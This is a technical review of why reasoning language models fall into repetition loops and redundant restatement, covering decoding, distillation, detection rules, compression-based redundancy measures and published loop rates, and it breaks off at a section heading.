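# Repetition and Redundant Restatement as Failures of Reasoning Language Models

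## What repetition looks like and how a reasoning model writes

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Such a model may write the same thing over and over, word for word or in new words, on problems it cannot solve and sometimes on problems it can. Some runs go on like this until they reach the token limit, the most text the operator allows in one run, and end without an answer.

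*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical example from MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The domain of log(x²) is given as "x < a or x > b", and the task is to find a + b. The logarithm is defined for every x except 0, so a, b and their sum are all 0. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes that the question gives no particular values for a and b, that it should think again, and that the domain is all real numbers except 0. Instead of setting a and b to 0, it then writes that a must be less than 0 and b greater than 0. It repeats this paragraph until it reaches its length limit and never gives an answer.

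### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one token and appends it to the text. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out in an undated explainer that this procedure does not check for repeated paragraphs. Each chosen token also becomes input for the next step, so if the model has written a paragraph twice, it reads both copies before it writes the next one.

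The simplest way to pick is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The same input then always gives the same output, and no chance event can knock a loop off course. The alternative is to draw a token at random, and two settings control the draw. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities. If the model gives token $i$ the raw score $u_i$, then at temperature $t$ its probability is

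$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

As $t$ falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, so temperature 0 means greedy decoding. The second setting is for top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced as "nucleus sampling". It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that set.

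Generation stops when decoding picks the end-of-sequence token from the vocabulary. If decoding never picks it, generation continues until it reaches the token limit. Reasoning models also use a marker to close the trace and open the answer.

Suppose a model has finished a paragraph and only three tokens can follow: "Wait" with probability 0.6, "So" with 0.3 and the end-of-sequence token with 0.1. Greedy decoding picks "Wait", and does so on every later pass as long as "Wait" remains the most likely token. Temperature 0.5 lowers the end token's probability to about 0.02, and temperature 2 raises it to about 0.19. Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 removes the end token because "Wait" and "So" already cover 0.9. Sampling at temperature 1 without top-p gives the model a 10% chance of stopping at each pass, so if these probabilities stay the same, it has about a 12% chance of still running after twenty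 passes.

Real loops are somewhat like this. Zhang and colleagues found that the end-of-sequence token was among the five most probable candidates at the end of a cycle in 87.5% of cases, but decoding selected another token each time. A token in the top five can still have a very small probability, so this doesn't show that the runs were close to stopping.

### Where the habits come from

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Further training then shapes how it writes. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good responses, and the resulting instruction-tuned model usually answers fairly directly.

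From there, developers can make a reasoning model in two main ways. One is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate text written by a stronger teacher model. DeepSeek made the small model in the log(x²) example this way, using about 800,000 samples curated with its large model, R1. Another project, s1, used only 1,000 questions with their traces. The other way is reinforcement learning from checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

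Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that their distilled models repeated themselves more than their reinforcement-trained ones because the two training methods treat stopping differently. In distillation, the end-of-sequence token appears once, after a trace that may run to thousands of tokens, and has no more weight than any other token. The student can therefore become very good at producing text that resembles reasoning while learning little about when to stop. In reinforcement learning, a run that reaches the length limit without an answer gets no accuracy reward, so the reward depends partly on stopping in time.

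### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

People use "repetition", "looping" and "overthinking" loosely for at least four kinds of text. The invented examples below all come from one question: what is the smallest prime number above 90? (It is 97.)

The verbatim loop is the same span of text, word for word:

> So I need a prime above 90, and 91 is odd, so let me check 91.
> So I need a prime above 90, and 91 is odd, so let me check 91.

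Restatement can change the words while adding nothing:

> The question asks for the smallest prime that is larger than 90.
> In other words, of all the primes above 90, I want the least one.

Endless new attempts do change the content, but no attempt gets finished:

> I could divide each candidate by small primes. No, a sieve may be quicker.
> Or is there a formula for primes? Maybe I should count down from 100 instead.

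Extra checking comes after the model has already found the correct answer:

> 91 is 7 × 13, 93 and 95 are not prime either, and 97 is, so the answer is 97.
> Wait, let me check 97 again: 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it, so it is 97.

The log(x²) trace is a verbatim loop, as is a longer trace printed by Zhang and colleagues. In the longer one, a small model working on a lottery problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, writes "wait" 577 times and one paragraph 180 times. The model leaves the loop at one point but then starts repeating itself again, so leaving a loop does not guarantee that a model will finish. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) divides such loops into statement loops, where sentences recur, and numerical loops, where a long calculation such as a division becomes a repeating cycle of digits.

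Verbatim loops often begin as restatement. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trace one example in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, where they gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small distilled model, an AIME problem under greedy decoding. In the problem, twelve letters are paired at random, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the six words are sorted. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly works out the number of pairings, then explains several times, in slightly different words, that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order. Next it rephrases the goal of the problem a few times and starts on the pairs that include G. It then returns to the point about alphabetical order, its sentences get shorter and more alike, and eventually it repeats a single sentence continuously. Duan and colleagues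 report the same order in the statement loops they examined, where the meaning repeats before the wording does.

The line between restatement and a new attempt can be hard to draw. In a second trace from Pipis and colleagues, the same model has to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly finds that the four digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and the four in the even positions too. It then sets the last digit aside but still requires the three remaining even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. The model writes that this is a contradiction, goes back to the beginning, derives 18 again and runs into the same contradiction. It does this five more times. Each round looks like a fresh start and contains real algebra, yet nothing in it is new. (What finally ends the cycle is a different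 mistake.)

A separate problem arises when a model switches between approaches that really do differ and drops each before it can lead anywhere. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this "underthinking". A tool that detects repeated text would flag little in such a trace.

Extra checking is the mildest of the four, since the run normally ends with the right answer and the extra tokens only waste time and money. Qu and colleagues annotate a trace in which QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, is asked how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model gets 3 early on. It then confirms the result, looks for another reading of "half that much", checks whether the units might differ, parses the sentence again, looks for a trick and checks whether it misread the question. It uses 1,248 tokens, while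 a comparable instruction-tuned model uses 30.

A model can fall into a verbatim loop even after answering correctly. Pipis and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models often solve a problem, present the answer and then get stuck repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." These models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, probably because they got as far as presenting an answer more often. A loop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the problem was too hard.

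In other traces, the difficulty is visible in the text. Duan and colleagues often saw sentences like "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try ..." before a statement loop. They describe the model as unable to derive a solution "yet unwilling to terminate". "Unwilling" is figurative. In the trace, the model kept generating tokens such as "But" or "Wait" instead of the tokens that would have ended the trace.

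The kind of repetition also affects which remedies work. Sebastian Raschka notes that a rule forbidding the model to reproduce an earlier run of words can stop exact copying but still let the model repeat the same idea in different words.

### Earlier work, 2019 to 2023

Language models produced loops before reasoning models existed. Holtzman and colleagues studied them in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, under the name "neural text degeneration". They gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations and prefers the most probable. GPT-2 began to cite a study, then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. The researchers also generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods and counted those that ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. The share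 was 73.66% for greedy decoding and 0.36% for top-p sampling with p = 0.95, compared with 0.28% for human text. They found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated.

Their explanation was that human writing is not the most probable writing. People avoid stating the obvious, so they regularly use less predictable words, and a method that always picks the most probable continuation produces text that people rarely write. This explanation attributes much of the problem to decoding.

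Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective instead. Standard training rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability. They added a penalty, $-\log(1 - p(c))$, for each token $c$ that had already appeared in the context and was not the correct next one. In a second stage, they let the model write its own continuations and penalised the word sequences it repeated. They measured the share of four-word sequences in a 100-word continuation that duplicate another. With the decoding method unchanged (greedy), this share fell from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting real text.

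A loop tends to keep going because each repetition makes the next more probable. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect, called self-reinforcement, by repeating sentences such as "I love oranges" in the context and recording the probability the model gave each word in each copy. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the words were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off near a ceiling. The effect appeared even with strings of random words, and it was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which is the kind that greedy decoding produces. The model probably didn't learn this by copying human habits, since only 0.02% of the sentences in its training corpus of Wikipedia articles repeat the one immediately before. DITTO, the remedy proposed in the paper,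 trains the model on artificial passages made of one repeated sentence and teaches it to give each copy a lower probability than the last.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted training texts by how repetitive they were, divided them into six portions and trained a separate GPT-2 on each. Models trained on more repetitive portions produced more repetitive output. That is a correlation, but they also intervened by hiding some of the repeated words from the model's attention mechanism during training, and repetition in the output fell substantially. They argue that the earlier training remedies worked for the same reason, because each penalised repetition in the training data in some way.

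### Why the problem faded and came back

By 2023 loops had become fairly rare in chat systems such as ChatGPT, partly because the models were larger. In one family of models that Li and colleagues tested, repetition dropped sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Further growth helped less and less, and the model with 66 billion parameters still repeated itself a good deal.

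Instruction tuning seems to have reduced repetition more, provided that the examples were clean. The team measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences that duplicate another in the same text. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 47.79%. The table shows its scores after further training on three sets of examples.

| Training examples | Repetition in the examples | Repetition in the model's output |
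|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses | 5.54% | 15.08% |
| Alpaca mixed with examples built from Wikipedia text | 9.67% | 41.63% |
| The Wikipedia examples alone | 10.31% | 54.10% |

The three sets differ in more than their repetition, so the comparison can't show that repetition is the cause. It does show that instruction tuning alone doesn't fix the problem, because tuning on the Wikipedia examples left the model slightly worse than before.

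The training examples changed again with reasoning models. In a good reasoning trace, the model rereads the question, doubts a step, returns to an earlier point and tries again. Pipis and colleagues call these "cyclic actions" and argue that training on them makes loops more likely. In a teacher model's trace, each return usually leads to progress. A student model that has learned to write "Wait, let me go back" more reliably than the step that should follow can return to the same point indefinitely. Long traces also give it many more chances to do this than a thirty-token reply would.

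Making models larger is an unsatisfying answer to repetition, since part of the appeal of reasoning models is that small ones can make up for their size by writing more. The kinds of loops that different models produce also fit the explanation from training data. Duan and colleagues found numerical loops in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, but statement loops, which continue with words like "But" and "Wait", were mostly confined to reasoning models.

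## How repetition and redundancy are measured

Studies of looping generate thousands of traces, too many to check by hand, so they need a rule that a program can apply. The rule must specify how much text has to recur, and how many times, to count as a loop. Depending on these thresholds, one model's loop rate on the same set of outputs can be measured as 4% or 49%.

### Exact repetition

Most rules count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Pipis and colleagues classify a response as looping if some 30-gram, roughly a sentence, appears at least 20 times. For instruction-tuned models, which write shorter responses, they lower the threshold to 10. To test how much these numbers affect the share of responses classified as looping, they applied other versions of the rule to greedily decoded responses. The table shows the share that each version flags for three of their models.

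| Rule | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens, 60 times | 22% | 27% | 3% |
| 30 tokens, 20 times (default) | 37% | 30% | 4% |
| 10 tokens, 40 times | 41% | 38% | 6% |
| 10 tokens, 20 times | 47% | 59% | 16% |
| 10 tokens, 10 times | 64% | 84% | 49% |

Pipis and colleagues read responses that the loosest rule flagged but the default did not, and found that nearly all were false alarms. Mathematical writing reuses long expressions for good reasons, and one like (33/(2√14))y takes up much of a 10-gram by itself. They also report that varying the rule around its default doesn't change the order of the models, which is true within each model family but not quite across families. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loops more than OpenThinker3-1.5B at 20 repeats and less at 60, probably because its loops have longer cycles or start later, so fewer copies fit before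 the token limit.

A strict rule misses some real loops. Pipis and colleagues set a limit of 30,000 tokens, which fits only 20 copies of a 1,500-token passage, so a longer cycle can never reach the 20 copies the rule requires. A 150-token paragraph that starts repeating at token 28,000 doesn't count either, because only about 13 copies fit before the limit. The rule would also miss the contradiction in the divisibility-by-22 trace, which recurred about six times.

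*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looks for loops only at the end of the output. It studies Gemma 4, a family of instruction-tuned models that can also write a reasoning trace first, and prompts them for long factual lists such as the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*. Its first rule flags an output that ends with at least three consecutive, identical copies of a block of 5 to 40 tokens. Since 15 tokens of repetition can be enough, the rule can flag a loop that began just before the length limit. It misses loops that the model has already left and cycles longer than 40 tokens.

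Numbered lists need a second rule because the entry number changes on each line, so repeated entries never match exactly. For example, the smallest Gemma model got most of the first 47 constellations in a list right, then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. The second rule strips the list markers, ignores capitalization and spacing, and flags an output if at least four consecutive lines are then identical.

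Detectors meant to raise an alarm before a loop starts need different scores. Duan and colleagues report the share of loops flagged early, the share of normal runs that set off the alarm by mistake, and the average number of steps between the alarm and the loop. An alarm counts as early if it comes before the wording repeats, even if the meaning is already repeating. The average covers only loops that were flagged early, so a detector that misses most loops can still have a long average warning time.

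### Agreement with human readers

Lazaridis and colleagues checked their detector against people who read 81 outputs without seeing its results. Two initial judgments agreed on 69 outputs, and a third reader settled the other 12. The final count was 44 outputs with repetition and 37 without. Even careful readers disagreed about one output in seven, which limits how well any automatic rule can score.

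The detector flagged 41 outputs, and the readers confirmed 36 of them as loops, a precision of 0.878. It found 36 of the 44 loops, a recall of 0.818. Four of the five false alarms came from the list rule, because some formatting lines were empty after the program stripped their markers and so looked identical. The eight missed loops were long blocks in which the model restarted a list or repeated the same checks. These blocks ran past 40 tokens or changed a little each time.

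With only 44 loops in the sample, the recall could easily be off by ten percentage points. The team also chose the outputs partly based on the detector's results, so the precision in ordinary use could be quite different. On two easier tasks, listing the US states and the chemical elements, the detector flagged none of 256 outputs.

The same audit covered the detector in Antidoom, a method from the AI company Liquid AI. The detector looks for repeated spans to find verbatim loops, which Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* calls "doom loops". It made only one false alarm (precision 0.963) but missed 18 of the 44 loops (recall 0.591). Twelve of the missed loops were collapsed lists like the one ending in "Volans".

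Liquid AI's detector isn't always the more cautious one. When Lazaridis and colleagues ran both detectors on another model's answers to 400 prompts, Liquid AI's flagged 181 of the Qwen3.5-4B answers and their own flagged 74. The prompts came from Liquid AI's training material, while the audit used factual lists, so each detector may find more of the repetition it was designed for. Nobody labelled the 400 answers by hand, so it isn't known which count is more accurate. Loop rates from different detectors can't be compared, even for the same model.

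A language model can also act as the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same 81 outputs and agreed with the human verdict on 75. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.852. This agreement is high enough for the model judge to be useful, but using its verdicts in place of the human ones would have overstated the detector's recall as 0.925 instead of 0.818.

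### Repeated meaning

Rules that compare wording miss restatements that use different words. Lazaridis and colleagues saw this in the larger Gemma models, which could write thousands of tokens about one episode title, repeatedly saying in different words that they must be hallucinating and should start over. The team's detector flagged such a run only if the model began repeating a fixed phrase.

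Embeddings can be used to compare the meanings of texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) describes a system that compares each new response with earlier ones. If the cosine similarity with any of them is above 0.9 (it is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction), the system changes or stops the response. One could compare the paragraphs of a single trace in the same way, but this would probably also flag useful work. For example, "check whether 91 is prime" and "check whether 97 is prime" mean nearly the same thing, but the prime-number problem needs both checks.

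Other measures label each step by what it does, such as verifying a result or going back to an earlier point. *TRACES* (2026) counts the longest run of consecutive steps of the same type. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) uses a cycle rate and transition entropy, which is low when the type of one step makes the type of the next easy to predict. Both papers found more looping in incorrect traces. On entropy, *TRACES* found a more varied mix of step types in incorrect traces, while *The Tell-Tale Trace* found less varied transitions. These results can both be true, because a trace that alternates strictly between checking and backtracking has an even mix of two types and completely predictable transitions. Since the labels leave out the content of each step, all these measures count ten different checks in a row the same as one check repeated ten times.

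A reader can draw finer distinctions, such as the one in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) between repeating identical steps and endlessly proposing new attempts. But the model may still have needed text that these methods label as repetition. Researchers test this by removing the text.

### Compression

A compression program can measure redundancy without any threshold for length or count. The widely used library zlib replaces text that it has already seen with a short instruction to copy it. The measure is

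$$\sigma = \frac{\text{size of the compressed text}}{\text{size of the original text}}$$

and a low value means that the text is redundant. Take these two strings, each 40 characters long if a space follows every full stop:

> check 91. check 91. check 91. check 91.

> check 91. test it. try that. verify it.

Suppose each character takes up one unit and each copy instruction takes up three. For the first string, the program stores ten characters and one instruction to go back ten characters and copy thirty. The total is 13 units, so the ratio is 13/40, or 0.33. In the second string, the longest piece that recurs is " it. ", which is five characters including the spaces. Copying it saves two units, so the ratio is 38/40, or 0.95. A reader would call both strings repetitive, but only the first compresses well.

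Real zlib also gives common characters shorter codes, so ordinary prose shrinks too. It can find matches about 32,000 characters back, far enough to catch a repeated paragraph. It also handles text that changes slightly from copy to copy. In a trace from *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026), Phi-4-reasoning-plus goes through a list of rules to see which ones changed a character's underwear: "rule 11 didn't, rule 12 didn't", and so on up to rule 56. No 30-gram recurs because the number is always different, but most of each phrase is still a copy that zlib can shorten.

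Text length alone doesn't determine the compression ratio. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to write shorter traces and compares it with a version trained by an earlier method, ThinkPrune. The paper measures compression with gzip, which uses the same algorithm as zlib. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the new version averaged 1,172 tokens with a ratio of 0.423, and the ThinkPrune version averaged 1,128 tokens with a ratio of 0.388, so the slightly longer responses were less redundant. The original model's ratio was 0.356. In all five models compared, wrong answers were more redundant than right ones, with ratios of 0.323 and 0.364 in the original model. These answers were not matched for length, though, and a longer text gives a compressor more material to copy from.

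### Correct answers per thousand tokens

Kaiser and colleagues measure how many correct answers a model gets per token, then break the result into parts. Their basic measure needs only whether each run's answer was correct, how many tokens the model generated and whether the run reached the token limit. Companies that hide reasoning traces still report token counts, so the measure also works for closed models.

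Efficiency, written E₀, is the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens. A run can only be correct if it finishes, so accuracy equals the completion rate $c$ times the correctness among completed runs $a$. With mean length $\bar{T}$,

$$E_0 = 1000 \cdot \frac{c \, a}{\bar{T}}$$

The calculation totals the correct answers and the tokens across all problems before dividing. If it averaged a separate score for each problem, one lucky 10-token guess would score 100 and count as much as 1,000 correct answers of 10,000 tokens, which score 0.1 each.

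Consider two invented models. Model A finishes 60% of its problems, gets half of those right and averages 20,000 tokens. Model B finishes everything, gets 30% right and averages 5,000. Both have an accuracy of 30%. Their efficiencies are

$$E_A = 1000 \cdot \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{20{,}000} = 0.015 \qquad E_B = 1000 \cdot \frac{1.0 \times 0.3}{5{,}000} = 0.06$$

so B gets four times as many correct answers out of the same number of tokens. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a sum:

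$$\ln\frac{E_B}{E_A} = \ln\frac{1.0}{0.6} + \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} - \ln\frac{5{,}000}{20{,}000} = 0.51 - 0.51 + 1.39 = 1.39$$

B gains 0.51 by finishing more often and loses 0.51 because fewer of its finished answers are right. These cancel, so the entire fourfold difference comes from the length term.

The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't identify causes. Unfinished runs affect the length term as well as the completion term. If A's limit is 32,000 output tokens, the 40% of its runs that reach it contribute 12,800 tokens to the average of 20,000, and its finished runs average 12,000. Unfinished runs can also affect the correctness term. A may finish mostly the easier problems, in which case getting half of them right wouldn't show that it reasons better. Kaiser and colleagues call the method an accounting tool, not a causal model.

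#### Adjusting for the size of the problem

A long proof needs more text than a single addition, so the second layer of the method divides the number of tokens by the amount of work in each problem. Kaiser and colleagues tested four benchmarks and chose a unit of work for each. The unit is a step in the reference solution for GSM8K, a level of proof depth for ProofWriter (logical deduction), and a constraint in the clues for ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). The fourth benchmark, CogniLoad, is their own. It describes several people, gives a series of statements, such as that everyone wearing green socks changes their hat, and then asks about one person. Its unit is one condition to check or one change to make for that person.

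Dividing tokens by work gives the overhead, in tokens per unit. If $W$ is the work in a problem and $V$ the overhead, mean length splits into

$$\bar{T} = \bar{W} \cdot \bar{V} \cdot \kappa$$

where κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's) shows whether the overhead grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on a problem with 10 units of work and 4,000 on one with 100 units. The overheads are 100 and 40, with a mean of 70. Mean work is 55 and mean length is 2,500, so κ = 2,500 / (55 × 70) = 0.65. A value below 1 means that the model spends fewer tokens per unit on larger problems.

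On CogniLoad, κ was between 0.24 and 0.60 for all 25 models. Finished runs with wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as those with right ones, and GPT-5's wrong answers were 86% longer than its right ones. This suggests that these κ values did not result from models giving up early on large problems.

When a benchmark has no natural unit of work, Kaiser and colleagues use the length of a correct answer from the most efficient model that solved the problem. Where they could compare this scale with the one based on units of work, the two ranked the models by overhead in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 1.00. But the reference length depends on which models are compared. One model supplied it for about 90% of the CogniLoad problems, and removing the top three models lowered the agreement with the original order to 0.77.

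#### Results

All models had a shared limit of 32,768 tokens for the prompt and the output together. The table shows some of the CogniLoad results.

| Model | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | Completed runs | Correct among completed | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.153 | 98% | 91% | 5,869 |
| GPT-5 | 0.134 | 98% | 95% | 6,897 |
| o4-mini | 0.123 | 98% | 78% | 6,232 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.052 | 77% | 97% | 14,416 |
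| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.031 | 79% | 58% | 15,046 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 0.030 | 100% | 6% | 2,048 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.013 | 94% | 20% | 14,690 |

These models are from 2025, and the table is useful for showing how different problems can lead to similar scores. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and MiMo-7B-RL are about equally efficient. MiMo writes little and always finishes, but it is almost always wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is right far more often, but it writes seven times as much and a fifth of its runs never finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly always right when it finishes, and its overall accuracy is close to o4-mini's. It is less efficient because it writes more than twice as much as o4-mini and leaves almost a quarter of its runs unfinished.

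Across the 25 models, overhead ranged from 13.7 tokens per unit of work for MiMo to 127.0 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Problem length mattered more than any other feature of CogniLoad. Increasing it from 20 statements to 250 cut efficiency by roughly 70–90% for most models.

Model rankings were also more consistent across benchmarks for efficiency than for accuracy. Among the 14 open models run on all four benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.64 for efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy, although the uncertainty is wide with so few models. Token counts are a poor guide to GPU time, however. For the locally run models, the rankings by tokens and by estimated GPU hours had a correlation of only 0.33.

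Kaiser and colleagues also estimated how much text came after the answer. They cut each correct output at the first point where their program could extract the correct answer. This raised the median model's efficiency by 30% on CogniLoad but made almost no difference on the other three benchmarks. No real system could stop this way, because the method requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

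#### Unfinished and repetitive runs

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had the highest rate of unfinished runs, with 85.9% reaching the limit on ZebraLogic. The same model failed to finish only about 6% of runs on CogniLoad, so the rate depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the limit, and it doesn't directly measure looping, because a run can reach the limit while still making progress.

Kaiser and colleagues measured how many of the 4-grams near the end of unfinished runs were repeats, and how much of the text overlapped with the prompt. On CogniLoad, an average of 50% of the 4-grams were repeats and 78% of the text overlapped with the prompt. The averages were 29% and 56% on ZebraLogic, and 7% and 18% on GSM8K. They take the high CogniLoad figures as a sign that some models used up their tokens on redundant text. That is plausible, but four tokens is very short and CogniLoad's statements closely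 resemble one another, so a model that works through them properly will also repeat many 4-grams and copy a lot of the prompt. There are no figures for finished runs to compare these with.

The third layer of the method uses compression. Kaiser and colleagues calculated σ for 142,800 CogniLoad traces from the 12 models whose traces they could read, and weighted each trace by its number of tokens:

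$$q = \frac{\text{mean of } T\sigma}{\text{mean of } T}$$

This "compression density" ranged from 0.052 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 0.255 for GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model from Zhipu. A density of 0.052 means that zlib shrinks the text to about a twentieth of its original size.

Weighting traces by length changes the result. If every trace counts equally, the 1.5B model averages 0.175, slightly less repetitive than Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 0.157, so its longest traces must be far more repetitive than its typical one. The weighted figure is the relevant one for someone paying for tokens, but it is misleading as a measure of how often the model loops, because a few very long loops can dominate it.

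A model can also be wordy without being especially repetitive. EXAONE-Deep-32B, an open model from LG, used about 3.5 times as many tokens per unit of work as o3, yet its compression density of 0.214 was among the higher ones. In one trace, it repeatedly raises the possibility that it missed a statement and checks others. A loop detector would not help much in such a case. Compression density on one benchmark is also a poor guide to a model in general, since rank correlations between CogniLoad and the other three benchmarks were only −0.15, 0.20 and 0.32.

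### Long traces look repetitive

Nearly every measure of repetition tends to rise with the length of the text. If a measure counts occurrences, a phrase that appears once every 100 words will be counted ten times in a 1,000-word trace and once or twice in a 150-word trace. Dividing by length doesn't solve this, because the rate of repetition also rises with length, even when the way of writing stays the same. If a writer picks every phrase at random from the same stock of 100, on average about 4% of the phrases in a 10-phrase trace will repeat an earlier one, compared with about 57% in a 200-phrase trace.

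This effect misled the team at Sophea AI, an Athens company that trained open models to reason in Greek. They had concluded that a trained model looped 29 times less than the original. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), they withdraw that claim because the difference was purely an effect of length. The original model wrote a median of 1,010 words per trace, while one trained version wrote 150. They tried three definitions of looping, and all three mostly tracked length. The rate per token had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.85 with the number of words, and the rate within a fixed window had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.95 in models whose traces were shorter than the window.

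Kirouane and Petrocheilos now redefine or drop any behavioural measure whose correlation with trace length is 0.6 or more in either direction. This removed three of their original seven. The rule guards against false findings, but it can also reject valid measures. Looping makes traces long, so if most of the long traces in a set are loops, even a perfect loop detector would correlate strongly with length and be rejected.

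Their replacement measures excess length instead of repetition. They take the problems that at least 80% of the models get right and count how often a given model writes at least three times the median length for that problem. The original model did so on 98.0% of these easy problems and the trained ones on 0.2–12%. The original model's rate on hard problems was almost the same, 98.4%, so they conclude that it has no sense of difficulty. This seems too strong. Most of the models behind the median were trained versions with short traces, so a model that typically writes 1,000 words will exceed three times the median on almost any problem. The 98% may largely reflect that the original model writes more in general.

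*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) compares the 50 AIME traces that score highest on its measure of degeneration with the 50 that score lowest, and finds many more repeated 5-grams in the high-scoring group. It concludes that the score captures more than length, but the high-scoring traces were also much longer, so the comparison can't rule out length as the explanation. A fairer test would compare traces of similar length, or find a case where the higher-scoring traces are shorter but still repeat more.

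*The Tell-Tale Trace* gives stronger evidence on this point. It pairs 105 wrong traces from Llama3-8B with correct ones from Qwen3-14B on the same logical satisfiability problems. The wrong traces were about half as long but more cyclic, so length can't explain the difference. The two models may simply write differently, but wrong traces were also more cyclic in comparisons within one model family.

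## How often models loop, in tests and in use

Published loop rates range from 0% to 92%. The highest rate comes from a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, tested with near-greedy decoding on problems designed to provoke loops. Most of the 0% rates come from closed and instruction-tuned models answering exam questions.

### Competition problems under greedy decoding

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They generated 20 responses per problem at each temperature, without a repetition penalty, which would lower the probability of text the model has already used. The table shows the share of greedy responses that looped under their default rule (a 30-gram appearing at least 20 times).

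| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Greedy runs of the same problem are nearly identical, although small hardware rounding differences can make them diverge. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 60 than to 1,200, and a rate of 30% could be off by about 12 points in either direction. An error of this size is too small to explain the large gaps in the table. It could explain the gap between the two Phi-4 models, so there is no sign that the light reinforcement learning used to produce the "plus" version changed how often the model loops.

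Larger models loop less in both families that include several sizes. The two OpenThinker3 models learned from traces written by QwQ-32B, yet the smaller one loops in 30% of responses and its teacher in 4%. Pipis and colleagues argue that the extra loops must come from errors in what the student learned, because a perfect student would loop as rarely as its teacher. That seems right, but the student is also about twenty times smaller, so this comparison can't separate the effects of imitation and size. Size is not the only factor, because the two 1.5-billion-parameter models in the table differ by 46 percentage points.

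Models tend to loop more often on harder problems. For each model, the team ranked the 15 problems in each AIME paper by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the five hardest with the five easiest. Ranking by accuracy under greedy decoding could have made a problem count as hard simply because the model looped on it. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The other models showed the same pattern, except for the two Phi-4 models, which often loop after presenting an answer.

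The team also tested the Qwen and OpenThinker3 families on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and student models looped more than their teacher, so these patterns aren't limited to competition mathematics.

### A benchmark designed to cause loops

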